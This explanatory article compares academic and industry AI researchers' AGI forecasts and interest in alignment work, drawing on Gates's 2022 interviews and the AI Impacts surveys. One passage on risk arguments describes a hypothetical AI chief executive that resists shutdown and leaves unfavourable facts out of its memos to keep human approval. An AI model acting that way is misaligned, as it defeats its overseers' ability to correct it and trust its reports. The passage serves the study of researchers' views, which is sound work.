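# Academic and industry AI researchers: how they differ on AGI timelines and on alignment work

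## The claim, the two groups and what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive, and survey teams have collected their forecasts since at least 2016. People in the field call such a forecast a "timeline". It is usually the year by which a person, or a group as a whole, thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

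Industry researchers are commonly said to have short AGI timelines and academic researchers long ones. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in 2022 about advanced AI and its risks, called this "the usual claim" in 2023, and mentioned it because the interviews gave it little support. The second comparison is of the two groups' interest in alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, especially systems far more capable than today's. People who think AGI is near might be expected to find that work more pressing, but whether industry researchers are more interested in it is a separate question that the claim about timelines can't settle.

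Press coverage makes the usual claim look obvious. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) contrasted the views of two company heads with those of a professor. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever". Company statements have since become more emphatic. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds.

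Three executives and a professor are a poor sample, though, and Barfield's own article includes people who do not fit the pattern. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told reporters that scaling up large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) would not produce human-level AI; TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) now describes him as having left that post. Barfield names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn of dangers from powerful AI, as exceptions to academic scepticism. He also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could believe this and still expect AGI within fifteen years by some other method, so the figure does not show that they expect a long timeline.

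### Who belongs to which group

In this comparison, an academic researcher is someone whose main post or place of study is at a university. This includes PhD students, who supply much of what studies report as academic opinion. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed nine academics: five PhD students, one postdoctoral fellow and three professors. PhD students were also the largest group by rank among Gates's 97. Many of these students have not yet chosen between a university and a company, so they don't represent either group well.

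An industry researcher is someone employed by any kind of company to do machine-learning research or engineering. Some people hold university and company posts at the same time. Seven of Gates's interviewees belonged to both sectors and were counted on both sides of each comparison, which slightly shrinks any difference between the groups. Internships also blur the boundary. A doctoral student who spends a summer at a company is still mainly an academic, but the resulting paper may carry the company's name, and the student may have worked with models that nobody at the university can use. A research team that classifies people by the affiliation printed on a paper could put that student in a different group from a team that uses personal websites.

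People also change jobs, which can make them hard to place in either group. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away. Field and colleagues dealt with this problem by separating four former company scientists from seven current ones. The most quoted short forecasts also don't always come from companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) in 2027, runs the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) places him in a small circle of nonprofits, so his timeline isn't evidence about either sector.

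The distinction that matters most for the statistics is between company staff who publish and those who do not, because the larger surveys recruit from lists of authors. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. This was the third Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), drew 352 responses from 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. A separate team surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

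Inviting people who have published papers is a sensible way to find researchers, but it misses engineers who train large models at a company and publish nothing. These engineers may have the closest view of the newest systems, and they may also hold the most unusual opinions, in either direction. "Industry" in an author survey therefore means only the part of industry that publishes, and the surveys cannot show how closely that part resembles the rest.

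### What "industry" contains

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general models. Field and colleagues restricted the term to five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most machine-learning staff elsewhere do other work. A large technology firm may employ research groups that don't help build frontier models, as well as applied teams that adapt existing models to the firm's products. Start-ups range from a few people building on someone else's model to companies with their own research programmes.

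Studies define the industry group very differently. Field and colleagues exclude frontier labs from "industry", which leaves two research scientists at big technology companies and one start-up founder among their interviewees. The group therefore omits employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, the people the usual claim brings to mind. Gates's industry group was all 28 interviewees with a company affiliation. About half worked at firms with more than 50,000 employees and a few at firms with fewer than ten. Company size doesn't reliably show who works at a frontier lab, because a lab can be part of a giant company with thousands of engineers who have nothing to do with it. Grace and colleagues have a single row for industry in their published comparison by sector.

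So two studies could report opposite results for "industry" and both be correct. If frontier-lab staff expect AGI much sooner than everyone else but make up only a small share of publishing company researchers, their forecasts will hardly move an industry median. Conversely, an interview with someone at Anthropic is weak evidence of the views of a researcher who improves speech recognition at a telephone company.

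### What the forecasts are forecasts of

AGI has no agreed threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. In conversation with researchers, Gates used a description too loose for a survey: a very general system that could perhaps replace all current human jobs, so that one might have "a CEO AI or a scientist AI".

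The ESPAI surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The standard is demanding because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than human workers. A person who expects AI to do nearly all desk work within five years, and calls that AGI, can therefore give a much later date for HLMI without contradiction.

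The same initials have a second meaning. For their 2019 survey Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), wrote of "human-level machine intelligence", which machines reach when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. That is an easier standard. It tolerates a remainder of tasks that machines do badly, it takes the median worker as the comparison, and it drops the condition about cost. (For a smaller panel sample the team kept the older ESPAI wording.)

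Some ESPAI respondents instead get a question about "full automation of labour" (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. This definition is close to that of HLMI, yet the aggregate dates for the two milestones in the 2023 survey were about seventy years apart. Because the choice of question has such a large effect, industry and academic forecasts can show a gap between the sectors only if both groups answered the same question.

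Grace and colleagues calculated the timeline from three pairs of year and probability for each respondent, for instance a 10% chance within eight years, 50% within twenty-five and 90% within eighty. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. That single year doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. The 2023 aggregate gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but also a 10% chance by 2027, so a group with a "long" timeline may still take early arrival seriously.

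"Short" and "long" have no fixed meaning either. The shortest category in the analysis of Gates's interviews covered anything under fifty years. Turner's 18 months and a professor's forty years would both fall into it, although few people at a frontier lab would call forty years short.

### Alignment research and AI safety research

Alignment research addresses the problem that, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what ...", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in a well-known statement. Grace and colleagues presented this statement to their respondents. Gates illustrated the problem with an AI chief executive. Its owner wants profit without exploitation, running out of money or bad side effects, and has to express all of that as something a machine can optimise. A capable system may sacrifice whatever the owner leaves out or states badly.

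AI safety research is a wider field than alignment. It also includes robustness (keeping systems reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs), and some surveys add fairness and privacy. Grace and colleagues defined it as research that aims primarily to minimise the potential risks of AI, beyond what improvements in capability already achieve. Their examples included research on long-term existential risk, formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification) and policy research on public benefits. Some respondents saw a version that also listed detecting and reducing bias. Answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that respondents were reacting more to the general idea than to the examples.

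The meaning of "AI safety" may have narrowed since 2023. Mother Jones reports that a circle of nonprofits whose main fear is existential risk has nearly monopolised the term. Researchers who wanted more AI safety research in 2023 may have had verification or fairness in mind, while those who hear the term now may think first of human extinction. Either way, support for AI safety research does not translate directly into support for alignment research.

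### Four meanings of interest

"Interested in alignment" can mean at least four things, and studies have measured all of them.

The weakest measure of engagement with alignment work is having heard of it. Gates recorded separately whether researchers knew the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Knowing the terms shows that a researcher has been exposed to the topic, but little about what they think of it.

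Another is thinking that the work deserves more effort. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to the present level. Respondents could favour more of it without committing their own time or money. The questions on Russell's problem were more specific, with one on whether it is important and another on how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other problems in AI. Most respondents agreed that it is important, but they did not generally rate work on it above work on other problems.

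Worry about the risk is a separate matter. Surveys usually measure it as the probability a respondent gives to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. But researchers worry about different risks. Kersting told Barfield that he "can understand" the fear of a machine that slips out of control, but discrimination by existing systems concerns him far more. LeCun, as TVW quotes him, sees the biggest danger in "capture and centralized control of AI". Both men worry about AI, but neither would count as very worried on a question about extinction from misaligned machines.

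The last meaning is willingness to do the work. This depends on people's convictions, but also on circumstances such as whether a supervisor or manager would allow it, whether their skills fit, and whether they have a concrete problem to start on. Gates came to suspect that interviewees' answers partly reflected how free they felt to change topic, and some interviewees took alignment to mean ethics. People who say yes to an interviewer may also never change jobs or publish a paper on the subject, so stated willingness needs to be checked against what people in each sector do.

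A group that ranks higher on one of these four need not rank higher on the others. Company researchers could be more worried, for example, while academics are more willing to take up an alignment project. Two studies that each measured only one of these would then rank the groups differently.

For timelines and for each kind of interest, we therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether the two groups differ when they answer the same question. The second is whether any difference is between universities and companies in general, or between a few frontier labs and everyone else.

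## Interviews with 97 conference authors in 2022

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers between 2 February and 4 March 2022. The interviews covered when AGI would arrive, whether it would be dangerous and, in about half of them, whether the researcher would work on alignment. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who wrote the statistical analysis, compared the academics with the company researchers. The company researchers leaned towards slightly shorter timelines, and the academics were slightly more willing to work on alignment. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance in who was sampled.

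The interviews took place about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also preceded several large models that appeared in April and May 2022, including DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gates (2022) explained in *Risks from advanced AI June 2022*, a talk at Stanford, that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus moved their date for "weakly general AI" earlier when the papers on these models came out. Some interviewees might also have given earlier dates if Gates had called them in June instead of February. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period. Researchers mentioned the war, and Gates thought it might have made them more inclined to see the world as unstable.

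### Who took part, and how their answers became data

Ninety-two of the 97 interviewees had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that the first ESPAI survey also drew on. The project's web page, *Interviews*, describes the selection as random. Gates approached authors with a cold email that did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already worried about them. Authors with no interest in speculating about AI's future probably declined more often, so the 92 may differ from conference authors in general even if the list of people emailed was random.

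The other five interviewees were recruited through recommendations. Gates (2022) wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that they were generally more senior and had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". Five people out of 97 can't change the overall figures much, but they could affect the rarest answer, that the interviewee was already doing alignment research. Only three people gave that answer, and some or all of them may have been among the five.

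Sixty-six interviewees worked or studied only at universities, 21 only at companies, seven at both and three at research institutes. Shermohammed estimated their median age at about 30, based on the year each finished a first degree. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors, so the study is a poor guide to the opinions of senior academics.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with the benefits and risks of AI and asked what the world would look like in at least fifty years. Gates then asked three core questions, which were when AGI would come and what the interviewee thought of each of two arguments that it would be dangerous. Gates argued back when an interviewee raised an objection, so the interviews were more like discussions than questionnaires. Some interviewees spent so long on the early questions that they never reached the last ones.

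Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the work of turning the transcripts into numbers, which meant reading them and labeling each answer with a tag such as "under 50 years" or "won't happen", according to *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, the 2023 announcement of the results. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check the tags comprehensively. Neither of them worked blind, so they could have known who gave each answer. A tagger who expected company researchers to be bullish could have unintentionally created a gap between the sectors. Plain mistakes would tend to hide a gap, since misfiled answers make any two groups look more alike. Because the gaps turned out small, the mistakes are the greater worry.

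### When the interviewees expected AGI

Before asking whether very general AI systems would ever arrive, and when, Gates gave a long introduction that favoured a yes. Gates described the field's progress since 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, and what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do. Gates then asked interviewees to imagine that money and talent kept pouring in while algorithms and hardware kept improving.

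Seventy-three of the 97 interviewees (75%) said at some point in the interview that AGI would happen. *Interviews* reports that 32% of this group expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Another 21 people (22% of all interviewees) said AGI would never happen and did not later say otherwise.

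Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never come, and nine of them also gave a date. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, checked four of the nine and found that all four had said "never" before giving a date. (The document is dated 1 February 2022, the day before the first interview, but it discusses an analysis that came out a year later.) An hour with a well-prepared interviewer evidently changed some people's minds, so a written survey of the same researchers might have found more who said "never". This would not affect the comparison between academia and industry if the interviewer's arguments moved both groups equally, but nobody tested whether they did.

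The people who ruled AGI out most often did so because they could not see how the progress they knew about would lead to it. Gates also met researchers who thought that human biology or creativity was special, or that a machine would need a body and perhaps even a childhood like ours. Some believed that nobody could build AGI before neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Academics can hold any of these views, and so can someone in industry who trains recommendation systems for a shopping site.

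For some comparisons, Shermohammed recorded one answer per person: "wide range" if they had ever given one, and otherwise the soonest date they had named. On that basis, 19 of the 93 people with an answer expected AGI within 50 years, so a researcher who said 2065 would have been in the most bullish fifth of the sample.

### The split by sector, and why base rates matter

Shermohammed grouped the interviewees by their answer about AGI timelines and calculated what share of each group came from each sector. The academic share rose and the company share fell as timelines grew longer, which is what the usual claim predicts, though the pattern held only "very roughly". The academic share did not keep rising among people who said AGI "won't happen". This fits poorly with the stronger claim that academics expect AGI late or never, because if academics were more sceptical across the board, they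 should have been most over-represented in that group.

Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to give a very wide range of dates. Of the 19 people who did so, 79% were academics and 21% worked in industry. Academics, meaning people with a university post or place, also made up 78% (73) of the 94 people compared, so the 79% is almost no evidence that academics are less willing to commit to a date. The comparison left out the three people at research institutes.

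Fifteen of the 73 academics (21%) and four of the 28 company researchers (14%) gave a wide range. Two more company researchers with a wide range would have closed the gap.

An imbalance this large could also hide a real difference. If company researchers had been twice as likely as academics to expect AGI within 50 years, academics would still have made up 61% of those with short timelines, because the sample had 66 academics and only 21 company researchers. A reader who saw only the 61% might wrongly take it as evidence against the usual claim that company researchers expect AGI sooner.

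The taggers recorded even fewer people, 13, who had at some point put AGI more than 200 years away. If sector made no difference, about four of them would have worked at companies, and one person more or fewer would have shifted the company share by about eight points. A trend across groups this small can easily appear by chance.

To Gates, the proportions of academics and company researchers looked "relatively similar" across all the timelines. The lean towards shorter timelines in industry appeared in the raw counts rather than the proportions, and those counts were "very low". Elsewhere in the document, Gates wrote that neither age nor sector mattered in the interview data, and that a researcher's subfield and citation record were probably better predictors of opinion.

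Views may also have varied within industry. Among 25 company researchers with usable data, those at larger firms were somewhat less likely to say that AGI would happen at all (rank correlation −0.29, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). With so few people, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Shermohammed also computed hundreds of correlations without correcting for their number, so this one is at most a reason to collect more data.

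### Two arguments about risk

After timelines, Gates presented two arguments for thinking that advanced AI would be dangerous. The first was the alignment problem, illustrated with an AI chief executive. The second was about what Gates called instrumental incentives. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In this argument, the same AI chief executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them refuse.

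Fifty-five of the 95 people who responded to the first argument accepted it, and 55 of 91 accepted the second. Shermohammed used a generous rule, counting anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, whatever else they said. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 called it both valid and invalid.

Some of those who rejected the first argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch failures in testing before a system reached the public. Others pointed out that people are also badly aligned with one another. Gates replied that most people have far less power than a very general AI would, and that people resemble each other much more than they would resemble such an AI. Interviewees mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would not build systems with such incentives,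 or that human overseers would step in. Seventeen people volunteered that misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment.

Several researchers thought it too early to predict how future systems would fail. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to this objection, arguing that somebody worrying about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress without knowing about deep learning, and that today's researchers may be in the same position if AGI is 300 years and several breakthroughs away. The objection loses its force if AGI is 20 years away. Researchers who accept everything else Gates said can therefore still disagree about whether alignment is a problem for the present, because their timelines differ.

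To compare sectors, Shermohammed looked at who accepted both arguments. Thirty of the 68 academics who had responded to both did so, or 44%. The company figure was slightly lower, but the error bars overlapped heavily, and Gates summed up the comparison as "No differences". (In data from a larger survey in the same year, Gates found company researchers the more worried group.)

Familiarity with alignment probably varied more within industry than between industry and academia. Overall, 76% of interviewees had heard the term "AI safety" and 41% had heard of "AI alignment". Answering a question from the audience, Gates was not surprised that people at start-ups or in applied work had not heard of the second term, and said that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew it. Gates gave no figures, but the answer suggests that the industry group in this study combined two kinds of researcher who had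 heard quite different things about alignment.

### Willingness to work on alignment

Gates asked in several different ways whether interviewees would work on alignment research. Fifty-five people responded, and the taggers could sort 51 of the responses into three categories. Three people were already doing such work, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 35 said no. Those 35 include people who said yes but meant research on robustness, privacy or fairness in present-day systems.

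Forty of the 51 were academics, and 32% of them were interested in alignment work or already doing it. Shermohammed commented that academics seemed "a bit more interested" than people in industry. The published totals and percentages are enough to calculate the numbers of people behind that comment. The table counts the seven people with posts in both sectors as academics, and "others" means people who worked only at companies or research institutes.

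| Answer | Academics (73) | Others (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Already doing alignment research | 3 | 0 |
| Interested, with reservations | 10 | 3 |
| No | 27 | 8 |
| No usable answer | 33 | 13 |

Among people with a usable answer, 13 of 40 academics (32%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with three of 11 others (27%). If one of the eight non-academics who said no had said yes, their share would have been 36%, higher than the academics' share. The three people already doing alignment research were all academics, but this is similarly weak evidence of a difference, because three people drawn at random from this sample would all be academics more than four times in ten.

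The larger problem is in the bottom row of the table. Gates usually skipped the question with people who thought AGI would never happen or who had rejected the arguments about risk, because pressing them would have frustrated them. The question also came up more often in later interviews. As a result, 68% of those who rejected the alignment argument have no usable answer, compared with 33% of those who accepted it.

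The people left out were the most likely to refuse, so the overall figure of 31% (16 of 51) is too high as an estimate for conference authors. If everyone without an answer would have said no, the figure for the whole sample would be 16%, and academics would still be ahead, at 18% against about 13% for the others. But answers are missing for 54% of the others and 45% of academics, and nobody knows what these people would have said, so it is uncertain which group's true figure is higher.

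Among individual researchers, interest in alignment work fell as AGI timelines grew longer. All 16 people who were interested in alignment work or already doing it had said at some point that AGI would happen, and the three already doing it expected AGI within 50 years. The link is partly due to how the interviews were conducted, since Gates seldom asked people who thought AGI impossible whether they were interested. Only five of the 21 people who ruled out AGI gave a usable answer, and all five said no.

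Company researchers were slightly less keen on alignment than academics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if company researchers had shorter timelines and shorter timelines made people keener on alignment. Perhaps something about their jobs outweighed their timelines, but the differences are so small that there may be nothing to explain.

Gates had reason to doubt that the question about working on alignment measured conviction. Among the 50 people who responded to both that question and the alignment argument, those who rejected the argument were about as willing to work on alignment (31%) as those who accepted it (32%). Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Twelve said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. None of the twelve had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview (some had said no, and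 the rest had no usable answer), so expressing interest did not predict taking action, at least within half a year.

### How large a difference the interviews could detect

A study with too few people can miss a real difference, but we can calculate how large a difference this one would have detected. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference that isn't there, and they want at least an 80% chance (the "power" of the study) of finding one that is. To meet both standards, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

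Take any answer that about half of the interviewees gave, and compare the 66 people who were only academics with the 21 who were only in industry. The standard error of the gap is

√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/66 + 1/21)] ≈ 0.125,

or 12.5 percentage points. Multiplied by 2.8, this comes to 35 points. If 40% of academics expected AGI within a certain period, 75% of company researchers would have had to expect it before the study could reliably tell the sectors apart. The small industry group is responsible for most of this. Doubling the number of academics would bring the threshold down only to about 33 points, whereas doubling the number of company researchers would bring it down to about 28.

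For the question about alignment work, with 40 academics and 11 others, the same calculation gives 48 points. The observed gap was five points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points in favour of the others to about 35 points in favour of academics. The interval is only approximate because the sample is so small. The interviews are compatible with academics being anywhere from considerably less willing to much more willing than the others to work on alignment.

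Gates concluded that "this data doesn't particularly support" the usual claim of a gap in timelines between academic and industry researchers, but the study doesn't refute that claim either. It would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, which would be large enough to matter. Gates also saw a weak lean in the direction of the claim, so anyone who already believed in a moderate gap has little reason to stop.

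The interviews are evidence against a very large gap between company and academic researchers. A difference of 50 percentage points would have shown up about 98 times in 100. It is therefore unlikely that, among conference authors in early 2022, most company researchers expected AGI within 50 years while hardly any academics did. A reader who knew only the press coverage might well have expected a gap of that kind.

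Interviewing more people would not have fixed two limits of Gates's study. The shortest timeline category was too broad to separate a forecast of 15 years from one of 45. Gates also recruited nearly everyone through conference papers and analysed industry as a single group, so the results can't show whether staff at frontier labs differed from other company researchers.

Sample size is the easier problem to fix. A study needs about 390 people from each sector to detect a gap of 10 percentage points with the usual reliability. That is too many for hour-long interviews, but an emailed survey can reach them.

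## Timeline forecasts by sector in larger surveys

Surveys of conference authors have drawn hundreds and later thousands of answers, so they could detect much smaller gaps between the sectors than Gates's 97 interviews could. But the survey teams have mostly published a single AGI date for all respondents combined. Ash Jafari's *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compared the sectors using 2022 data and found that company researchers gave somewhat earlier dates, though its text doesn't say how much earlier. The surveys also show how much dates can shift for reasons unrelated to where people work, and a gap between the sectors is hard to interpret without knowing the size of those other effects.

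### From many answers to one date

All the ESPAI dates come from fitting a curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then averaging the curves. Half of the respondents get the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years, and the other half get the years and fill in the probabilities. The given years are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for most other milestones. Grace and colleagues say that an earlier survey introduced this discrepancy by mistake and that they kept it for consistency.

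Each person's gamma distribution gives the probability that HLMI has arrived by a given year. This probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two parameters control when and how steeply it climbs.

Suppose a survey has only two respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives it 10% within 19 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 140. Gamma curves happen to fit both sets of answers almost exactly. For Ana, the probability that HLMI has arrived after t years is

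F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/6) × (1 + t/6),

and Ben's curve has 36 in place of 6. After 22 years, Ana's curve stands at 88% and Ben's at 13%. The average is 50%, so the survey would report a date 22 years away.

If the analysts had averaged Ana's and Ben's 50% years instead, they would have reported 35 years. Averaging the curves gives an earlier date because Ana is almost certain of arrival by year 22, and Ben's widely spread forecast also allows some chance of an early arrival.

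A third respondent, Carla, thinks HLMI will never happen. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so Carla's curve stays at zero at any relevant date. The three respondents now average 50% only when Ana and Ben average 75%, which takes about 60 years, nearly four decades longer than without Carla.

This is relevant to the stronger version of the usual claim, that academics expect AGI late or never. If everyone in industry and four-fifths of academics thought like Ben, and the remaining academics said "never", the industry date would be 60 years away and the academic date 76. Most academics would agree with industry exactly, but a reader might conclude that academics in general expect slower progress. To distinguish this from a case in which every academic is slightly more cautious, we need the whole curve for each sector, or at least the share of people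 who say "never".

Instead of averaging curves, an analyst could reasonably report, for example, the 50% year of the middle respondent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines this choice in detail. Some respondents also misunderstand the question. In 2023, 206 people gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. The team dropped those answers.

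### How far the wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI, which concerns every task (1,714 usable answers), and 2116 for FAOL, which concerns every occupation (774 usable answers). This gap is odd, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

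Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents reached the FAOL question after answering questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off. The most common category of last job was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 write-in answers, so many respondents chose work close to their own. Some people may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks, or taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers.

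A smaller change in the question's wording also has a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and filled in the years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and filled in the probabilities put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years weights the two groups equally, and nobody knows which form of the question gives the better forecast.

The team also estimated the date indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gives a median of 19 years until their area reaches that level. This is close to the direct HLMI answer and far below the 93 years for FAOL, though one area reaching human level is not the same as AI doing everything.

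If a survey found that company researchers gave HLMI dates ten years earlier than academics did, that gap would be about a seventh of the one between the HLMI and FAOL dates. It would also be smaller than the effect of asking people for a probability by a given year instead of a year for a given probability. Random assignment spreads the wordings roughly evenly over both sectors, so the gap would still be a real difference in answers, but it would be weaker evidence of a difference in expectations. People whose dates move by decades with the wording probably don't have a firm date in mind, and the two sectors might read the same words differently. For example, an engineer who ships products could be quicker to call a task "done" than a professor who studies the cases where systems fail.

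### Conference authors' forecasts since 2016

The table gives the results of the first three ESPAI surveys as Grace and colleagues calculated them. Each date combines the answers of academics and company researchers.

| Survey | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

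Each date is based on fewer people than the total number of responses suggests, because most respondents saw only some of the questions. In the 2016 survey, the HLMI date comes from 259 people and the FAOL date from 97. In the 2022 survey, the numbers were 461 and 202.

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds. They invited 2,652 authors, and 524 took part. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, even though their threshold was easier to meet. Respondents may have reacted to the general idea and paid little attention to the exact threshold. The team also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. Their 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. These dates also combine all respondents,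 so they don't show whether the sectors differ.

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts started with researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, randomly assigned half to another survey team, and contacted about 4,271 of the rest. Of these, 17% responded. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put the 50% date 37 years away, in 2059, and small corrections to the analysis later moved it to 2060. In its summary of the results, AI Impacts doesn't break the forecast down by workplace, and it warns against comparing the survey directly with the one by Zhang and colleagues, who had reworded many of the questions.

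Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. In that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the survey team widened its invitation from two publication venues to six. The change in who answered explains little or none of the shift, because in 2023 the HLMI dates of people who had published at the two original conferences differed from everyone else's by about three months.

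The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continued the trend toward earlier dates. Its 50% year for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. That date combines respondents from both sectors, so it doesn't show whether academic and industry researchers differ. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the answers were already about 21 months old, and respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

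The shift between 2022 and 2023 can look like a difference between sectors if the sectors were surveyed at different times. If academics had been surveyed in summer 2022 and company researchers in autumn 2023, company researchers would have seemed to expect HLMI 13 years sooner, even if the sectors had agreed with each other on both occasions. Gates's interviews took place a few months before the 2022 survey, so comparing their forecasts with more recent ones from frontier labs raises the same problem.

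### Comparing the sectors within one survey

AI Impacts published the answers to its 2022 survey, and Jafari sorted them by workplace. Industry researchers were "somewhat more aggressive on HLMI timelines", meaning they gave earlier dates. Jafari called this "not a huge surprise".

In the same list of findings, Jafari called the differences between the sectors on questions about risk significant but used "somewhat" for timelines, which suggests that the timeline result is weak. The error bars in the analysis show one standard error, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When two such bars just touch, the difference between the groups is at most 1.4 times the standard error of that difference, and chance alone produces a difference that large at least one time in six. Jafari also cautioned that the work had not been rigorously examined and that some questions had few respondents.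 The analysis kept every question with 30 or more.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues published separate HLMI curves by the region where respondents took their first degree, by time in the field and by number of citations. They did not publish curves for academia and industry, but they did compare the two sectors on some of the questions about risk.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers came close to testing the usual claim that academic and industry researchers differ on timelines. To find out whether the people who answered resembled those who did not, they took a random sample of 369 respondents and used public information to find their gender, region, seniority, citations and workplace. They then compared these characteristics with respondents' beliefs about when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. Most showed no statistically significant association. The researchers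 named region and gender as the exceptions, so workplace presumably showed none.

It is possible to estimate how large a gap this check could have missed. Among people who filled in the years themselves, the average time until a 50% chance of HLMI (leaving out extreme answers) fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.6 to 17.4 years, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.5 years. About 230 people answered in this form in 2022 and 875 in 2023. If s is the typical spread between individual answers, then

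2.5 ≈ s × √(1/230 + 1/875),

which makes s about 34 years.

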